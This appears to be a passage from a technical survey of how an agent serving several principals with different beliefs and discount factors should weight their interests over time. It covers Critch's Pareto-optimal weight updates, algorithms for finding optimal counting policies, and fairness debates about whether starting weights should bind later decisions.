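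*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) shows case by case that no fixed weights produce the better policy. With equal weights, the robot splits the cake. If Alice's share of the weight is more than two thirds, she gets the whole cake whatever its color. At exactly two thirds, the robot is indifferent between giving Alice everything and splitting the cake, but even if it breaks the tie by color, Bob can't expect more than 20.

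The remedy is to multiply each principal's weight by the probability that principal assigned to the robot's observations. After the robot sees red, equal weights become 0.9 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob. Giving Alice the whole cake is then worth 27 in total, while splitting it is worth 20. Critch proves that a policy is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy is better for both principals by their own beliefs, exactly when it follows this rule from some pair of starting weights and judges each principal's prospects by that principal's own beliefs.

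Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, tested such an agent in a small grid world. Principal 1 wanted it to reach one goal and believed that every move succeeds. Principal 2 wanted it to reach another goal and believed that a move fails with probability 0.2. In a world where moves always succeeded, the agent first headed for principal 2's goal. Each success multiplied principal 2's weight by 0.8 and left principal 1's unchanged, so after eight successes principal 2's weight had fallen to 0.17 of its starting value. The agent then turned towards principal 1's goal. In a world where moves could fail, the first move failed, which reduced principal 1's weight to zero.

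A string of successful moves thus changes the weights exactly as discount factors of 1 and 0.8 would. When the agent can observe the state, one formula covers both effects. Principal $i$ values the future at $\gamma_i(s,a)$ times an average over next states $s'$, weighted by that principal's own probabilities $P_i(s'\mid s,a)$. After the agent has reached $s'$, the new weights must therefore be proportional to

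$$w_i(s)\,\gamma_i(s,a)\,P_i(s'\mid s,a).$$

If all principals agree on the probabilities, $P_i$ is a common factor and drops out, as does $\gamma_i$ if they agree on the discount factors. When the principals agree on both, Harsanyi's fixed weights are enough.

The weights can also be interpreted through Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence. Critch shows that the agent behaves as if it were unsure whose view of the world is correct and revised its opinion with each observation. Discount factors allow a similar interpretation if we treat each one as the probability that the process continues for another step. If a lottery picks one principal at the start, with the starting weights as probabilities, and the process then stops at random at that principal's rate, a longer run makes it more likely that the lottery picked a patient principal. The normalized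 weights are exactly the probabilities that each principal was picked, given that the process is still running.

The two kinds of shift have different justifications. Critch compares the belief-driven shift to settling a bet that both principals were glad to make. The comparison assumes they know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If Alice knows Bob has evidence she has not seen, she has reason to change her mind instead of betting against him. Critch lists such exchanges of information as an unsolved problem. If the agent judges everyone's prospects by its own probabilities, as Pitis proposes, there are no bets to settle, and only the discount factors move the weights.

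A principal who loses such a bet may regret making it. Desai and colleagues simulated what the losing principal would expect at each point. Principal 2's expectations stayed high until the agent turned away and then fell sharply, while principal 1's collapsed after the first failed move. Desai and colleagues note that a losing principal may be tempted to end the cooperation. With constant discount factors, an impatient principal loses influence gradually and can calculate the whole decline in advance.

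## Computing the best policy, and the cost of ignoring history

The augmented state can take infinitely many values, so a computer can't fill in a table with an entry for each one. It doesn't need to if every principal has a constant discount factor, and operations researchers knew this decades before Pitis's theorem. Feinberg and Shwartz (1994), in *Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Criteria*, studied an agent that maximises a sum of discounted returns, each with its own discount factor. Their applications included investments, production and projects of different durations, but the same mathematics applies to principals.

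They proved that in some problems, every stationary policy, even one that chooses actions at random, falls short of the best value by at least some fixed amount. They also proved that with finitely many states and actions, some deterministic counting policy is optimal, and that after some step it no longer needs its counter and always takes the same action in a given state.

The Procrastinator's Peril is a small example of the shortfall. With only one state, a stationary policy must play with some fixed probability $p$ at every step. That earns $p$ for the play objective and $3(1-p)$ for the work objective, so the sum is $3 - 2p$, at most 3.00. Playing once and then working forever gives 3.20.

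### Why the counter can stop

*Markov Decision Processes with General Discount Functions* (Carmon, 2007) sets out the construction behind these results, which augments the state with a step counter instead of the weights. Each state $s$ becomes a pair $(s,t)$, where $t$ is the number of steps taken, and the aggregate discount factor is $\gamma_1$, the largest of the principals' discount factors. After $t$ steps, principal $i$'s rewards therefore have weight $w_i(\gamma_i/\gamma_1)^t$. The classical result for ordinary MDPs then guarantees a best policy that depends only on $(s,t)$.

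The ratio $\gamma_i/\gamma_1$ is below 1 for everyone except the most patient principal, so the weights on the other principals' rewards shrink towards zero over time relative to the weight on the most patient principal's. In a finite problem, there is a smallest amount that the most patient principal can lose from a single action that is suboptimal for them. Carmon and Shwartz (2008), in *Eventually-stationary policies for Markov decision models with non-constant discounting*, compare this loss with the most that the other principals together could gain. Once the shrinking weights make that gain smaller than the loss, an optimal policy takes only actions that are best for the most patient principal.

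In the hotel example, Alice's discount factor is 2/3 and Bob's is 1/3. Alice does best if the hotel expands at once. Waiting a year first reduces her value by 0.67 million dollars, the smallest loss she can take from a suboptimal choice. Bob's value ranges from 2 to 4.5 million, depending on when the hotel expands, so he can gain at most 2.5 million. His weight halves each year relative to Alice's. After two years, his largest possible gain counts for only 2.5/4 = 0.625 million, which is less than Alice's smallest loss of 0.67 million, so an optimal policy cannot wait any longer.

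The argument needs finitely many states and actions because otherwise there might be no smallest mistake. Carmon notes a related problem with near ties. When two actions are exactly tied for the most patient principal, the next most patient one can decide between them. Changing the largest discount factor slightly usually breaks the tie and avoids this extra round, but as the change gets smaller, so does the smallest mistake, and the number of steps before the counter can stop grows without limit.

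There must also be a most patient principal, who must discount the future at least a little. Krass, Filar and Sinha (1992), in *A Weighted Markov Decision Process*, combined a discounted return with a long-run average reward, which no finite delay affects. Feinberg and Shwartz point out in their survey *Mixed Criteria* that such problems may have no optimal policy. In the hotel example, suppose Alice cares only about average yearly income. She gets 6 million a year if the hotel eventually expands, however late, and 3 million if it never does. Bob gains a little from each year of waiting. The sum therefore rises towards 10.5 as the expansion is delayed but falls to 7.5 if it never happens, so for every plan to expand there is a better plan to expand later.

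### Working backwards from the limit policy

Bahmani and colleagues published a very similar algorithm in 2026, without citing the earlier work, and analysed how long it takes to run. It has four steps:

1. Find the *limit policy*, the stationary policy that the agent will eventually follow. Solve the problem for the most patient principal alone. Where several actions are equally good for this principal, keep all of them and let the next most patient principal choose among them, and so on.
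2. For every state, action and principal, compute the gain or loss from departing from the limit policy once and then returning to it.
3. Find a step $\kappa$ after which no departure can pay.
4. Work backwards from step $\kappa$ to the start. For each state and step, choose the action with the highest total of its own gain and the expected gains from later departures.

If $V_i(s)$ is principal $i$'s value from following the limit policy, one departure changes it by

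$$\Delta_i(s,a) = R_i(s,a) + \gamma_i\,\mathbb{E}\left[V_i(s')\right] - V_i(s).$$

Measured from the start, the same departure after $t$ steps is worth $\gamma_i^t\,\Delta_i(s,a)$. The combined value of any policy is the combined value of the limit policy plus the expected sum of these changes over all steps and principals. This holds because the value subtracted at each step cancels the next-state value added one step earlier, leaving only the rewards. The algorithm can therefore stop at step $\kappa$, since the limit policy's value already includes all later rewards.

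The limit policy for the hotel is to expand at once, which is worth 11 to Alice and 2 to Bob, or 13 in total. Waiting one year lowers Alice's value by 0.67 and raises Bob's by 3 + (1/3)(2) − 2 = 1.67. The table shows the effect of each further year of waiting, as valued from the start.

| Year in which the hotel waits | Change for Alice | Change for Bob | Change in the sum | Sum if it expands the next year |
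|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.67 | 1.67 | 1.00 | 14.00 |
| 1 | −0.44 | 0.56 | 0.11 | 14.11 |
| 2 | −0.30 | 0.19 | −0.11 | 14.00 |
| 3 | −0.20 | 0.06 | −0.14 | 13.86 |

The hotel should wait in years 0 and 1 and expand in year 2. Waiting forever gives 13.5, with changes that total −2 for Alice and 2.5 for Bob.

This example needs no real backward calculation, because the only choice is when to expand. In general, an action may lose value by itself but lead to a state where a later departure gains more, so the algorithm has to look ahead.

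With three or more principals, the algorithm also can't stop just because the change in the sum has become negative. Suppose the principals' discount factors are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and a departure from the limit policy changes their values by −1, +5 and −6. At the start, the departure changes the sum by −2. One step later the change is −0.9 + 3 − 1.8 = 0.3. It stays positive through step three, then is negative from step four on. The agent might therefore follow the limit policy at first, depart from it for a while and then return.

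Bahmani and colleagues avoid stopping too early by adding up the changes one principal at a time, from the most patient to the least, and checking every partial sum. In this example, the partial sums at the start are −1, +4 and −2. Because one of them is positive, the departure might still be beneficial later, once the third principal's loss has faded. At step four, all the partial sums are below zero for the first time. Bahmani and colleagues prove that once no partial sum is positive, none will be positive at any later step, so the algorithm can stop when this holds for every state and action.

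A designer may also want to guarantee one principal a minimum. Feinberg and Shwartz (1995), in *Constrained Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Rewards*, show that if any policy meets such constraints, some optimal policy becomes stationary and deterministic after some step. Before that step it may have to randomize, but this adds at most as many extra actions as there are constraints. For example, suppose Bob must receive at least 4.3 million. Expanding after two years gives him 4.22 million, and expanding after three gives him 4.41 million. The best policy waits two years, then expands with 58% probability and otherwise waits one more year. The sum falls from 14.11 to 14.06.

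### What a stationary policy loses

A deterministic stationary policy for the hotel either expands at once or never does. The better of the two is worth 13.5, which is 4% less than the best counting policy. A stationary policy that chooses at random does slightly better. If it waits with probability $p$ each year, the sum is

$$\frac{11 - 8p}{1 - \tfrac23 p} + \frac{2 + p}{1 - \tfrac13 p},$$

where the first term is Alice's value and the second is Bob's. With $p = 3/4$, Alice gets 10 and Bob 3.67, for a total of 13.67. Bahmani and colleagues give this total but print the probability of waiting as 1/4, which would yield only 13.25. The best probability is about 0.81, which gives 13.68.

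That is still 3% below the best value. Randomizing each year makes the expansion date random. With $p = 0.81$, the hotel expands immediately in 19% of cases and waits at least six years in more than a quarter. The policy's value is an average over all these dates, and no date gives a value above 14.11. The same ranking appears in Krass, Filar and Sinha's work on mixtures of discounted and average rewards, where deterministic stationary policies do worst, randomized ones do better and time-dependent ones do best.

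Losses can be much larger when the discount factors are far apart. In one single-state example, play earns 0.99 for a principal with a discount factor of 0.01, and work earns 0.01 for a principal with a discount factor of 0.99. Always playing and always working are each worth 1, and so is any stationary mixture of them. Playing once and then working forever is worth 0.99 + 0.99 = 1.98, so every stationary policy loses about half the available value. The impatient principal gets almost all of its value from the first step, but a stationary policy must play with the same probability at every step.

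Finding the best stationary policy is harder than finding the best policy that can use history, so a designer who accepts some loss by ignoring history does not get an easier calculation in return. Bahmani and colleagues prove that deciding whether any stationary policy reaches a given combined value is *NP-hard*, meaning that an efficient method for it would also solve a large class of problems for which no efficient general method is known. This is true even for two principals with identical rewards.

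The proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a decision process. The puzzle consists of clauses such as "x or not-y or z", and the goal is to set each variable to true or false so that every clause contains at least one true term. In the decision process, "x" and "not-x" are separate states, each with the same two exits. The "true" exit gives both principals a reward of -1 immediately and +1 at every later step. The "false" exit gives them +1 immediately and -1 at every later step.

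The principals' discount factors are 0.54 and 0.4, so the better exit depends on when the agent arrives. After two steps, the "false" exit has a combined value of 0.003 and the "true" exit −0.003. After three steps, the "true" exit has a combined value of 0.006 and the "false" exit −0.006. Chance first picks a variable or a clause. If it picks the variable x, the agent chooses between "x" and "not-x" and arrives after two steps. If it picks a clause, the agent chooses one of the clause's three entries and arrives after three steps.

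A stationary policy must take the same exit every time it visits a state. To get the highest value, it needs a "false" exit at "x" or "not-x" for every variable and a "true" exit at at least one entry of every clause. Such a policy exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A counting policy does not have to solve the puzzle, because it can take the "false" exit after two steps and the "true" exit after three.

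### How long the calculation takes

Bahmani and colleagues prove that their algorithm finds the best counting policy in *polynomial time*, meaning that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, if the discount factors are not too close together. More precisely, for any two neighbouring discount factors $\gamma_i > \gamma_{i+1}$, the quantity

$$\frac{1}{\gamma_i/\gamma_{i+1} - 1}$$

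must not grow faster than a power of the problem's size. It is 0.5 for factors of 0.9 and 0.3 but 98 for 0.99 and 0.98. The number of steps the algorithm may have to examine grows roughly in proportion to it, because when two principals are almost equally patient, the ratio of their weights changes very slowly.

They tested the algorithm on randomly generated decision processes with two actions per state, using a desktop processor and about 8 gigabytes of memory:

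- **Number of states.** With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.3 and up to 2,000 states, the running time grew linearly. They also ran processes with up to 100,000 states and six principals. In these, finding the limit policy took most of the time, and the linear growth they report leaves that part out.
- **Number of principals.** With 30 states and between 2 and 101 principals, whose discount factors were evenly spaced from 0.99 to 0.05, the time again grew roughly linearly.
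- **Spacing of the discount factors.** With 30 states and two principals, a run took about 0.3 seconds when one discount factor was 1.32 times the other, less than 0.02 seconds when it was four times as large, and about 0.01 seconds at 16 times.

These tests show that the method is practical for problems small enough to list state by state. They measured only running time, so they don't show how much value stationary policies lose in typical problems.

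For nearly equal discount factors, Bahmani and colleagues construct a family of problems in which the counter has to run for a very long time. The two factors are $n/(2n-1)$ and $(n+1)/(2n+1)$, both of which approach one half as $n$ grows. In one state, the agent can stay, which is slightly better for the more patient principal, or leave, which is much better for the other. Staying eventually becomes the better choice for the sum, but only after many steps, because the less patient principal's larger stake fades slowly. The step $\kappa$ is 762 for $n = 10$ and 120,324 for $n = 100$. For $n = 1000$ the paper gives 165,953,878, but its formula gives about 16.6 million, so the printed figure seems to be missing a decimal point.

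This is a serious obstacle to finding the exact optimum but hardly matters in practice. With $n = 10$, a reward at step 762 counts for less than $10^{-200}$ of the same reward today. Carmon describes a cruder method that avoids the problem: choose a number of steps $N$ large enough that nothing after it matters much, solve the first $N$ steps backwards, and follow any stationary policy afterwards. If no reward is larger than $R$ and there are $m$ principals, the result is within $\varepsilon$ of the best value as long as every principal's discount factor satisfies

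$$\frac{R\,\gamma_i^N}{1-\gamma_i} \le \frac{\varepsilon}{2m}.$$

For the problem with $n = 1000$, 24 steps are enough to come within a millionth of the best value. More patient principals require more steps. With the same rewards and a discount factor of 0.999, the bound is nearly 23,000 steps, which is still manageable when there are few states.

Neither algorithm covers discount factors that vary with the state and action, which Pitis allows. If the owner is more patient than the council in some states and less patient in others, the ratio of their weights can rise and fall forever, so there may be no limit policy. Stopping the calculation after $N$ steps still works if all the discount factors stay below some number less than 1, but the table then needs an entry for every ratio of weights the agent could reach, not just for every step.

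### Learning the values from experience

These algorithms require a complete list of rewards and transition probabilities. A reinforcement learning agent usually has neither and must estimate the value of its actions from experience. The standard method, *Q-learning*, keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and choosing the best actions afterwards. After each step, it moves the estimate towards the reward the agent received plus the discounted estimate for the next state.

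An agent with several principals could keep one such estimate for each of them, indexed by the step as well as the state, and act on the weighted sum. Suppose it takes action $a$ at step $t$, receives a reward $r_i$ for each principal and arrives in state $s'$. It first finds the action that is best there for the principals together, using their accumulated weights:

$$a^* = \arg\max_b \sum_i w_i\,\gamma_i^{\,t+1}\,Q_i(s',t+1,b).$$

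It then updates every principal's estimate with that principal's own reward and discount factor:

$$Q_i(s,t,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q_i(s,t,a) + \alpha\left[r_i + \gamma_i\,Q_i(s',t+1,a^*)\right],$$

where $\alpha$ is a small number that sets the speed of learning. If we multiply each of these updates by $w_i(\gamma_i/\gamma_\Sigma)^t$ and add them up, the result is exactly the ordinary Q-learning update for the combined reward in the expanded process. The weighted sum of the estimates therefore converges whenever ordinary Q-learning converges there.

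Chen and Allen (2025), in *Non-stationary and Varying-discounting Markov Decision Processes for Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a form of Q-learning converges when its estimates depend on the step and its discount factor may vary with the step and the transition. In a grid world whose rules change over time, it found the best routes, while ordinary Q-learning failed. Their agent has a single reward, but so does the expanded process once the rewards are combined.

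All the principals' estimates must use the same next action $a^*$. Training a separate agent for each principal and adding up their estimates would be simpler, but each agent would then assume that later actions will be the best ones for its own principal. For example, suppose Bob's weight in the hotel example is 1.2 instead of 1. The best plan is still to expand after two years, but Bob's agent assumes that if the hotel waits now, it will never expand, so it estimates his gain from waiting as 2.5 instead of 1.67. Adding its estimates to Alice's makes the hotel wait three years, which lowers the weighted sum from 14.96 to 14.88.

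Several systems already have parts of this design. In robotics, *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025) describes a neural network that estimates a separate value for each component of the reward, but with one discount factor for all of them. *Multi-critic Learning for Whole-body End-effector Twist Tracking* (2025) uses three networks to evaluate a legged robot's locomotion, arm movements and step timing. For each group of rewards, it estimates how much better an action is than the robot's usual behavior, then normalizes the estimates and adds them up.

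For an agent with several principals, normalization would remove the scale of each principal's estimates, so a principal's weight would depend on how widely those estimates happen to vary in the latest batch of data. An agent that has to reduce a principal's weight by a specific factor at each step would need to keep the original scale.

*Intelligent Autonomous Intersection Management* (2022) gives each objective its own discount factor in an agent that controls traffic at an intersection. But the agent keeps only one combined value and picks a single discount factor at each step based on the rewards it has just received. If those rewards depend only on the state and action, so does the discount factor, and Pitis's theorem applies. The agent can't discount each objective's future value at its own rate because it has merged those values into one number.

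The closest trained system comes from research on *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a reward after $t$ steps has the weight $1/(1+kt)$ for some constant $k$. With $k = 1$, this is the average of $\gamma^t$ over all discount factors between 0 and 1. A hyperbolic discounter is therefore like a group of principals who all want the same thing but differ in patience. In *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019) trained an agent to estimate values for many discount factors at once and to act on a weighted average of them. The weights stayed fixed, so the agent restarted its discounting at every step, like the procrastinator.

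Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, corrected this by shifting the weights at every step, using the rule Millner and Heal derived for groups of people. They compared the two versions on 50 Atari video games, with three training runs per game. The agent with shifting weights did better in 39, with a median improvement of 18% and a mean of 40%. Part of this advantage could have come from knowing the step count, so they also gave the count to an agent that kept the inconsistent objective. The agent with shifting weights still did considerably better.

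The comparison is good evidence that the shifting weights can help a neural network learn, although the training runs were a fifth of the usual length. It does not test conflicting goals, because the Atari agents applied every discount factor to the same game score. The robots have separate rewards with a common discount factor. Nobody appears to have published a trained agent that shifts weights in this way among several principals whose rewards and discount factors both differ.

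## Whether the starting weights should bind later decisions

An agent that carries accumulated weights keeps to the plan it made at the first step, so the starting weights determine everything it does afterwards. Impatient principals lose the most from this. *Temptation and self-control for the impure benevolent planner* (Hayashi, Kiguchi and Takeoka, 2023) gives an example in which a planner divides one unit of a good between two people in every period, and each person's enjoyment is the logarithm of their share. To maximize the sum of their discounted values, the planner divides each unit in proportion to the accumulated weights. With discount factors of 0.5 and 0.9, the impatient person gets half of the first unit, 36% of the second, 9% of the fifth and 0.3% of the eleventh. Similarly, in decision processes, the limit policy of Bahmani and colleagues serves the most patient principal first.

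Hayashi and colleagues expect that the less patient people may eventually object to the original plan if they are the majority. A planner who starts again in the second period would divide the second unit equally, which is what the impatient person wants. But the patient person can object to that change, because the original plan was efficient and any later change that helps one of them hurts the other. An equal division would cut the patient person's share from 64% to 50%.

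### The power of the first step

Ferejohn and Page (1978), in *On the foundations of intertemporal choice*, studied rules that rank infinite streams of outcomes for an infinite sequence of generations, and concluded that discounting "fails a test of fairness". Bossert and Suzumura (2010), in *Multi-Profile Intergenerational Social Choice*, restate Ferejohn and Page's theorem. It covers rules that work for all possible preferences, respect unanimous strict preferences, and compare two streams using only the generations' rankings of those two. If such a rule also satisfies stationarity, which means that removing a first period shared by two streams doesn't change their ranking, then the first generation must be a dictator, meaning that whenever it strictly prefers one stream, the rule ranks that stream higher, whatever the other generations prefer. The first generation has this power because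 stationarity only lets us remove periods in order, starting with the first.

Ferejohn and Page left open whether any such rule exists. Bossert and Suzumura prove that none does, using only one set of preferences. In the fishery, suppose that odd-numbered generations want the bay open in their own year and even-numbered ones want it closed in theirs. If two plans have the same first year, the first generation prefers the one that opens the bay in year three. Plan A closes the bay in odd years and opens it in even years, so every generation gets the opposite of what it wants in its own year. Plan B does the reverse, so every generation prefers it.

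Adding a closed year before each plan delays the rest of the plan by one year, so "closed, then A" gives all generations after the first what they want, and "closed, then B" gives them the opposite. The first generation also prefers "closed, then A", because the bay is then open in year three. A rule that respects unanimity must therefore rank "closed, then A" above "closed, then B". By stationarity, it must also rank A above B, although every generation prefers B.

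Bossert and Suzumura object that this form of stationarity removes the first year but still counts the first generation's preferences, and they propose removing those as well. If each generation cares only about its own period, a rule can then satisfy the conditions, but it is still a dictatorship in chronological order, where the second generation decides only when the first is indifferent, and so on.

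An agent with accumulated weights violates stationarity, so Ferejohn and Page's theorem does not apply to it directly. Pitis cites the theorem but adds that control by the first step is, in a sense, the definition of time consistency. If the second decision maker must rank every plan as the first one did, the first one's ranking already determines the second one's choice.

The first decision maker could be a neutral party who adds up the values of all later ones, each of whom evaluates the whole future from their own step on. Under strong Pareto, each of them gets a positive weight. The weights must also have a finite total, or the sum could be infinite even when every value is bounded. The weight left for everyone after step $T$ therefore shrinks to zero as $T$ grows. If the weights fall by a tenth per step, the first hundred decision makers hold all but 0.003% of the total. Pitis calls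 this a "finite prefix dictatorship" and considers it not much better than dictatorship by the first step. The name slightly overstates the problem, because later decision makers can still determine the choice when the earlier ones are nearly indifferent.

Ignoring dates doesn't work either. Pitis considers choosing the stationary policy with the highest average value over the states it visits in the long run. In the Procrastinator's Peril, that policy is to work forever, which is worth 3.00 at every step. But playing once before starting work is worth 3.20 to the first decision maker and doesn't lower the value for later ones, because they only look ahead. Playing again at the second step would lower the first decision maker's value to 3.18. The first step is special only because no decision maker comes before it. Pitis connects this example to a known result that no rule for endless streams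 of utility can both satisfy the Pareto principle and treat every generation equally.

### The twins and their bequest

Binding weights are easier to defend when the same people are present throughout. Millner and Heal imagine identical twins with equal wealth, impatient Ada and patient Bertha, who inherit a cousin's fortune on their 60th birthday. A time-consistent planner gives each twin half and never needs to revisit the division. A time-invariant planner who returns ten years later finds that Ada has spent far more than Bertha, disregards the past, and divides what is left equally.

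Suppose each twin receives 100,000 dollars, earns no interest and values spending logarithmically. Ada's discount factor is 0.8, so she spends a fifth of her balance each year. Bertha's is 0.95, so she spends a twentieth of hers. After ten years, Ada has about 10,700 dollars and Bertha has about 59,900. Dividing the total equally would take 41% of Bertha's savings. These balances are 100,000 times $0.8^{10}$ and $0.95^{10}$, the same factors that the weight rule gives. In this case, Ada's lower weight reflects the money she has already spent.

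Millner and Heal think most people would hold Ada responsible for her spending. They explain this intuition with the lifetime total that also accounts for the falling weight on Constantine. If $x_t$ is past consumption, $c_t$ is consumption $t$ years from now and $\beta$ is the person's discount factor, then lifetime utility after $\tau$ years is

$$Q_\tau = \sum_{t<\tau}\beta^t U(x_t) + \beta^\tau\sum_{t\ge 0}\beta^t U(c_t).$$

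Nobody can change the utility they have already received, so a person who cares about it makes the same choices as one who cares only about the future. The planner therefore can't infer from Ada's choices which measure to use. A consistent planner's weights on lifetime utility stay constant, because the factor $\beta^\tau$ already accounts for the shift in the weights on future utility. A planner who divides the money again looks much less fair when judged by lifetime utility, because keeping constant weights on the twins' *future* utility is equivalent to multiplying their lifetime utility by $1/\beta^\tau$, which after ten years is 9.3 for Ada and 1.7 for Bertha.

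But the lifetime measure does not settle the question, because it discounts Ada's spending at 70 from the standpoint of her 60th birthday and so already gives priority to her younger self's view. Millner and Heal offer two reasons to use it. People may still benefit from remembering what they consumed, and even if they don't, the date of the bequest may matter morally.

Hayashi argues that some such reason is necessary. In a version of Aesop's fable, the ant and the grasshopper each have two units of food in summer. The ant saves one, and the grasshopper eats both. Splitting the saved unit in winter would give the ant 1.5 units over the two seasons and the grasshopper 2.5. To reject the split, a judge has to refer to the summer. But Hayashi calls a judge a "slave" of the past if they reject it only because everyone accepted the arrangement in summer. Hayashi wants the same ethical principle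 to hold at each date, with weights that depend on the history.

The conflict can arise even when people have the same discount factor. *Time-consistent fair social choice* (Miyagishima, 2023) gives the example of Al, who was rich and wasted his money, and Bill, who was poor and saved. Both have a discount factor of 0.5 and get utility equal to the amount they consume. Al has consumed 20 units and will have nothing from now on, while Bill has consumed nothing and will have 10 units in every later period. A planner who ignores the past and always helps whoever will be worse off from now on would transfer 2 units per period from Bill to Al.

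Judged from the start, that transfer raises Al's value from 20 to 22 and lowers Bill's from 10 to 8. In another pair of plans with the same values, both people first get 8 units, and then either Al gets 12 units per period and Bill gets 2, or Al gets 14 and Bill gets nothing. By the Pareto principle and time consistency, the planner must prefer to take Bill's last 2 units and give them to Al, which contradicts the rule of helping the worst off. Miyagishima keeps Pareto and time consistency but compares people's whole lives. This supports taking the past into account, but it goes further than the weight rule by giving priority to whoever has had the worst life.

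### The oil field and later generations

The twins were present when the planner divided the money. Millner and Heal contrast them with a nation that discovers enough oil to last for generations and invests the income in public goods. In each generation, some citizens want to extract the oil quickly and others care more about their descendants. The citizens alive at any time vote on how much to extract. The next generation will weigh its members' opinions for itself, and it has no reason to give the impatient ones less influence because their grandparents already had their turn.

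Millner and Heal therefore find time invariance more plausible in this case as a description of what generations will do, but their ethical proposal is time-consistent. It adds up the lifetime utilities of everyone who will ever live, with a weight for each person, and disregards what people today think their descendants deserve. That protects people who cannot vote yet, but someone still has to choose their weights in advance.

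The two examples suggest a rough test for an agent with several principals. If the same principals remain and the patient ones gave something up early, resetting the weights takes back what they were promised. If new people take over, they never agreed to the bargain, so the case for binding them has to rest on the plan being fair to them.

### Resetting the weights all at once or gradually

Pitis proposes two compromises. Both rely on discounting, which makes the distant future matter little to the first decision maker. In the Procrastinator's Peril, playing once and then working for 30 steps earns 3.09, more than the 3.00 from working forever, whatever the agent does afterwards. Even 25 steps of work would be enough.

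The first compromise is *N-step commitment*, in which the agent accumulates weights as usual but resets every factor to 1 every $N$ steps. In the Procrastinator's Peril, it plays once in every $N$ steps, which is worth 3.04 to the first decision maker if $N$ is 10 and 3.19 if $N$ is 30. But each block of $N$ steps has its own dictator, and at every reset the agent suddenly stops taking earlier preferences into account.

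The second compromise, *historical discounting*, spreads the reset over time. At each step, the agent mixes the updated weight with a fresh one:

$$y_i \leftarrow \eta\left[y_i\,\frac{\gamma_i(s,a)}{\gamma_\Sigma(s,a)}\right] + (1-\eta)\,w_i^{\text{new}}.$$

Here $y_i$ is principal $i$'s total weight, including the starting weight, and $w_i^{\text{new}}$ is the weight that a decision maker starting at this step would choose. The number $\eta$ ranges from 0, where the agent starts afresh at every step, to 1, where it is fully time-consistent.

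To see how high $\eta$ has to be in the Procrastinator's Peril, set $\gamma_\Sigma$ to 0.9 and all fresh weights to 1. The weight of work then stays at 1, because its own discount factor is also 0.9. If $r$ is the weight of play, the next weight is

$$r' = \tfrac{5}{9}\,\eta\, r + 1 - \eta.$$

Suppose the agent makes each choice as if its current weights would change consistently from then on. As in the original example, it plays when $r > 0.6$. It starts with $r = 1$ and plays. After one step, $r = 1 - \tfrac49\eta$, which is below 0.6 only if $\eta$ is above 0.9. Over time, $r$ falls towards

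$$r^* = \frac{1-\eta}{1-\tfrac59\eta},$$

which is below 0.6 only if $\eta$ is above 0.6. The agent therefore plays exactly once when $\eta$ is above 0.9, a finite number of times when it is between 0.6 and 0.9, and forever when it is 0.6 or lower. At exactly 0.9, play and work tie at the second step.

| $\eta$ | $r$ after 1 step | after 2 steps | after 3 steps | in the long run | Steps of play | Value at the first step |
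|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 1 | 3.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 2 | 3.18 |
| 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 3 | 3.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.69 | endless | 1.00 |

Pitis says that any sufficiently high $\eta$ produces the plan of playing once and then working. The calculation confirms this, but with a moderate $\eta$ of 0.5, the agent procrastinates forever, as it would with no memory.

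The thresholds also depend on $\gamma_\Sigma$, which had no effect on decisions while the agent was fully consistent. Fresh weights are always on the original scale, so a smaller $\gamma_\Sigma$ makes the old weights count for more relative to them. If $\gamma_\Sigma$ is 0.5 instead of 0.9, an agent with $\eta = 0.5$ plays twice and then works. A designer who uses historical discounting therefore needs a reason for choosing a particular $\gamma_\Sigma$.

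In Pitis's numerical example, the preferences change over the first ten steps. The weight of the play objective falls steadily from 1 to 0 as a new objective replaces it. The new objective has a discount factor of 0.9 and gives 0.5 for play only if the agent has not played in the previous nine steps. Work keeps a fresh weight of 1. Once the change is complete, the best plan is to play every ten steps. The first-step values in the table are Pitis's, and the last column gives the same plans' values from step ten on under the new preferences.

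| $\eta$ | What the agent does | Value at the first step | Value ten steps later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 0.30 | plays 5 times, then every 10 steps | 2.635 | 3.20 |
| 0.50 | plays 3 times, then every 10 steps | 2.932 | 3.25 |
| 0.90 | plays, works 14 steps, then plays every 10 | 3.105 | 3.18 |
| 0.95 | plays, works 23 steps, then plays every 10 | 3.163 | 3.07 |
| 0.98 | plays, works 50 steps, then plays every 10 | 3.198 | 3.00 |
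| 1 | plays, then works forever | 3.200 | 3.00 |

With $\eta = 0.98$, the first decision maker loses almost nothing, but the new plan starts so late that it barely helps the people ten steps later. With $\eta = 0.90$, the first decision maker loses 3% and the later ones get most of what they could have had. Starting afresh at every step is worse for both than $\eta = 0.50$, because the extra play at the beginning also delays the next play that the new objective rewards.

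### Fairness with a fading memory

Researchers on fair allocation have arrived at a similar formula for a different reason. Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, study an agent that hands out resources and has to remember what each person has already received. If it stores running totals, the numbers grow without limit. They propose to shrink the old total at every step before adding the new benefit $u_i$:

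$$Z_i \leftarrow \gamma_p Z_i + u_i.$$

If no single benefit exceeds $u_{\max}$, the total never exceeds $u_{\max}/(1-\gamma_p)$, however long the process runs. With $\gamma_p = 0.99$, a benefit loses half its influence after 69 steps.

In their experiment, an agent gave two items per step to two of ten people, and two of the ten could always make good use of them. The agent was rewarded mainly for improving fairness. With full totals, it learned to be fair when episodes lasted up to 500 steps, but at 10,000 steps it did no better than an agent with no memory. Agents with fading memory still learned at every length. This is good evidence that fading memory helps in practice, but each agent trained for only a million steps, or a hundred of the longest episodes, and more training might have helped the agent with full totals.

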